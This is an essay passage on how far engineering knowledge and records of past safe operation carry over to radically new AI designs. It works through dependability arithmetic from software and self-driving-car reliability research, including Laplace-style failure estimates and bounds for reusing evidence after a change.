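| Category | After a new arrangement of known parts | After a new operational principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fundamental design concepts | Engineers still know how each part works, but not the best layout | They lose the concepts at the level that changed, and may keep them at lower levels |
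| Criteria and specifications | Users' wishes stay the same, but some tests no longer fit | Users' wishes may stay the same, but engineers have to find new measurable targets |
| Theoretical tools | Most still work, and some formulas need an extra term | General theory still works, and fitted curves do not |
| Quantitative data | Data on single parts still help if the parts stay within their tested range | Only data about hardware, users and tasks still help |
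| Practical considerations | Most still help | Some still help, such as how to keep thousands of processors running |
| Design instrumentalities | Methods still work once there is a new baseline | General strategies still help, and judgement about details does not |

General theory stays valid longest as designs change. The formula for the standard error of a test score applies to any system that takes the test. The lower limit on a language model's loss, *E*, also holds for predictors of any design, although engineers have to estimate it from experiments.

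The formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, needs more care. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network does about two when it processes the token, a multiplication and an addition, and the training procedure does about four more when it works backwards through the network to find out how to change the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any given token, so an engineer who put the full number into the formula would get an estimate about 18 times too high. A system that learned without the backward step would need a different formula, but an engineer could find it by counting operations in the same way.

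Criteria for evaluating current AI systems can fail to carry over to a radical design. Sutskever thinks of a superintelligence as something like a very gifted 15-year-old, which would know little at first and learn each job after its release. Present tests assume that a system's parameters stay the same after the test. A benchmark score for Sutskever's system at release would not measure how well it worked a year later, which is what customers would want to know. People would still want the system to be honest, but engineers would have to find a way to measure honesty in something that keeps changing.

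Results from sweeps and ablations would lose the most value, because a good learning rate for one kind of network may be meaningless for another. But some of the field's data are not about AI systems. For example, METR's figures for how long skilled people take to do its tasks would still be valid if a completely new kind of machine attempted those tasks.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason to expect less knowledge to carry over in software than in mechanical engineering. Bridge designers can design for more stress than the bridge will ever meet and rely on it to behave at least as well under lighter loads. Software generally has no comparable single measure of stress, and a program can fail on one combination of inputs while working on all the similar ones. They add that people often use software to build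 radically new systems, whose designers cannot benefit much from earlier successes. AI models have some continuity, since their average scores usually change smoothly with size. But a model's response to one particular malicious web page is more like a program's response to one particular combination of inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider stepwise improvement, in which engineers change a trusted product a little at a time. This can produce great confidence, but only if the interactions between the parts are simple and well understood. Even in mechanical structures, strengthening one part can shift strain to another that was not designed to bear it. Evidence from some large software systems suggests that, after many repairs, the next repair is as likely to make the system worse as better.

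So the second premise is wrong for theory and for many facts about hardware, tasks and users. It is nearly right for fitted curves, settings and engineers' judgement of how a system will behave. Losing that knowledge is serious for forecasters, because what survives would let them estimate a new system's running costs long before they could predict what it will do.

### What ten thousand successes are worth

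The third premise is about evidence, so arithmetic can test it. Suppose that engineers have used a kind of device *n* times without a failure. Suppose also, as in the calculation for hours of testing, that every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely at the start. After *n* successes, each rate gets a weight of pⁿ, and the average success rate is

∫p·pⁿ dp / ∫pⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

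so the chance that the next use fails is 1/(n + 2). After 9,998 successes it is one in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini used this rule to ask how far engineers can trust a software development method that has always worked. If ten projects out of ten have succeeded, the chance that the next one fails is still one in twelve. Separately, they noted that the new product may not belong to the same population as the old ones, because it may have an important feature that nobody has seen before.

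Let *q* be the chance that the new system is of the same kind as the old ones, and *h* the chance that a system of an unknown kind fails. The chance of failure is then

F = q/(n + 2) + (1 − q)h

With 9,998 successes, a 95 per cent chance that the new system is of the same kind, and *h* = 1/2, this comes to 0.000095 + 0.025, or about 2.5 per cent. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

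| Past successes, *n* | Chance of the same kind, *q* | Chance that an unknown kind fails, *h* | Estimated chance of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 9,998 | 95% | 50% | 2.51% |
| 999,998 | 95% | 50% | 2.50% |
| 9,998 | 99% | 50% | 0.51% |
| 9,998 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9,998 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The first ten thousand successes reduce the estimate from 50 per cent to 2.5. A hundred times as many reduce it by only about a further hundredth of a percentage point. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from doubt about whether the new system is of the same kind, which more successes with the old kind cannot remove. An engineer who wants a lower figure should compare the two designs.

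Successes with the old kind are evidence about the new system unless *q* is zero, meaning the engineer is certain that it is of a different kind. In that case the formula gives them no weight because it treats systems as either the same kind or wholly unknown, whereas a turbojet and a piston engine both use compressors and alloys and obey the same laws of heat.

The formula can also overstate the engineer's evidence, because it treats every success as an independent trial. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs did not fail independently, partly because some inputs were difficult for all of them. Ten thousand passed tests of one language model, or of several models trained on much the same text, may therefore provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent trials. The lack of independence matters less than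 it might seem, since at *q* = 95 per cent even 98 independent successes give an estimate of about 3.5 per cent.

### Where the one half comes from

The 1/2 comes from the same formula with *n* set to zero, so it reflects ignorance. But it depends on how someone describes the possible outcomes. If an engineer lists only success and failure and treats them as equally likely, failure gets a probability of one half. If the engineer lists four equally likely outcomes, in which the system works, works badly, breaks harmlessly or causes a disaster, a disaster gets one quarter. The system is the same in both cases, so we cannot choose between the figures from ignorance alone.

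Where an assumption may be false, Littlewood and Strigini mention the more cautious option of setting *h* to 1, which means supposing that the system will fail if the assumption is false. This makes sense for a regulator who has to approve an aircraft, but a forecaster who always did it would predict that every new kind of machine will fail. Setting *h* to 1 raises the estimate to about 5 per cent, while setting it to 10 per cent gives about 0.5 per cent, so the choice of *h* changes the estimate tenfold, far more than a million extra successes would.

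Knowledge that carries over from normal design can help with this choice. Whittle had never seen a turbojet fly, but the laws of motion and heat let him judge its chances much better than by assuming a probability of one half. Someone considering a new kind of AI system can ask how much it would cost to train, whether its method has worked on small problems, and how earlier attempts at new methods turned out. The third premise leaves this knowledge out, because it treats everything outside normal design as equally unknown.

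The *q* is harder to justify. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They ask how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Nobody could answer with a number, and nobody could put a number on the similarity between a language model and an agent that learns on the job either.

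Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. They wrote that how much engineers can justifiably claim depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and what is generally known about systems of that type. They were disappointed that so few people had recorded how well the available methods work. For instance, nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. With such records, engineers could base a figure like 95 per cent on more than a feeling.

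### Old evidence after a change

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) studies the staged approach that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which each failure-free period supports a prediction for a longer one. For self-driving cars, the length of the predicted period depends on what engineers believed before the first car drove.

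Suppose they start with a probability θ that the car has no dangerous fault at all, and make the most pessimistic assumption about the rest. Let *u* be the chance that a car with such a fault would have got through the past period without an accident, and let the future period be *k* times as long as the past one. The chance of getting through the future period as well is

(θ + (1 − θ)u^(1+k)) / (θ + (1 − θ)u)

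with *u* set to whatever value makes the result lowest. For a future period five times as long as the past one, the results are:

| What engineers believed at the start | Chance of no accident in the future period |
| --- | --- |
| No knowledge, every failure rate equally likely | 17% |
| 50 per cent sure that there is no dangerous fault | at least 65% |
| 90 per cent sure that there is no dangerous fault | at least 94% |

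The record of past operation is the same in all three rows, and only the engineers' knowledge of the design differs. This explains a dispute that Bloomfield and Rushby describe. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, criticises companies that justify expansion by test miles alone, but accepts the method when engineers have good grounds for their initial confidence.

Bishop and colleagues assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, drop part of this assumption. They object that assessors usually either reuse old evidence in full or throw it away. In their example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will continue in spring and summer. The car is the same, but the mixture of situations is different, with difficult ones making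 up 9 per cent instead of 14. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The assessor is 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one situation in 10,000.
2. Because difficult situations are rarer in summer, the assessor is also 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.
3. The car gets through a number of situations in each season without failing.
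4. The assessor considers every set of starting beliefs that fits the first two steps, and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000.

With 200 summer situations and no winter ones, this confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter situations raises it to about 89.9 per cent, as would adding about 120 summer ones. Here too, further winter driving adds less and less, and the limit on what it can add depends on the assessor's beliefs in the first two steps.

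This is the simplest kind of change, since the device stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes other methods that apply a vehicle's record of safe operation to a modified version, assuming the modification was an improvement.

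All these methods need a defensible belief about how the new case relates to the old one. If the assessor had no such belief about winter and summer, the worst case would include seasons with nothing in common, and winter driving could not raise the guaranteed figure at all. This is the strongest support for the third premise, and it applies to a radical design whose relation to current systems nobody understands. But an engineer who can say what the two designs share, and why that part should work no worse in the new one, does have a defensible belief about how they relate.

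### Who can tell that a design is radical?

Anyone who says that future AI systems will be radical designs needs engineering knowledge of the current operational principle and normal configuration, and of what would count as departing from them. Byrnes, for example, could not have separated imitation from reinforcement learning without knowing in detail how language models acquire their behaviour. So if practitioners' knowledge were completely irrelevant to future systems, nobody would have good grounds for the premise that those systems will be radical designs.

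The usual reply is that practitioners may recognise a radical design too late. Kasper's engineers called a redesigned machine a copy, and the 1940 committee judged the aircraft gas turbine impractical although one had already flown. Specialists are most likely to miss a change in something they have stopped thinking about. Outsiders can miss it too, but they may be less sure that nothing has changed.

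Secrecy makes engineers more likely to recognize a new principle late. When Patel asked how developers should rethink training, Sutskever said he had many opinions but "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". A company could be working on a new principle now while engineers elsewhere keep forecasting from the old one. But a new principle can start on a small scale. Sutskever recalled that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors. Engineers inside the company might therefore have years to study small versions before the design matters to anyone else.

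How much late recognition matters depends on how often it happens. Suppose that 20 out of 100 new systems are radical designs, and that engineers spot 15 of them beforehand and raise no false alarms. They will treat the other 85 as normal, and 80 of those, or about 94 per cent, will really be normal. That is close to the 95 per cent used earlier. If they spot only 5 of the 20, the share falls to 80 out of 95, or 84 per cent, and the estimated chance of failure rises from about 3 per cent to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has real ones for AI. To get them, researchers would need to ask engineers in advance which new systems they consider normal, and then check which of those systems surprised them.
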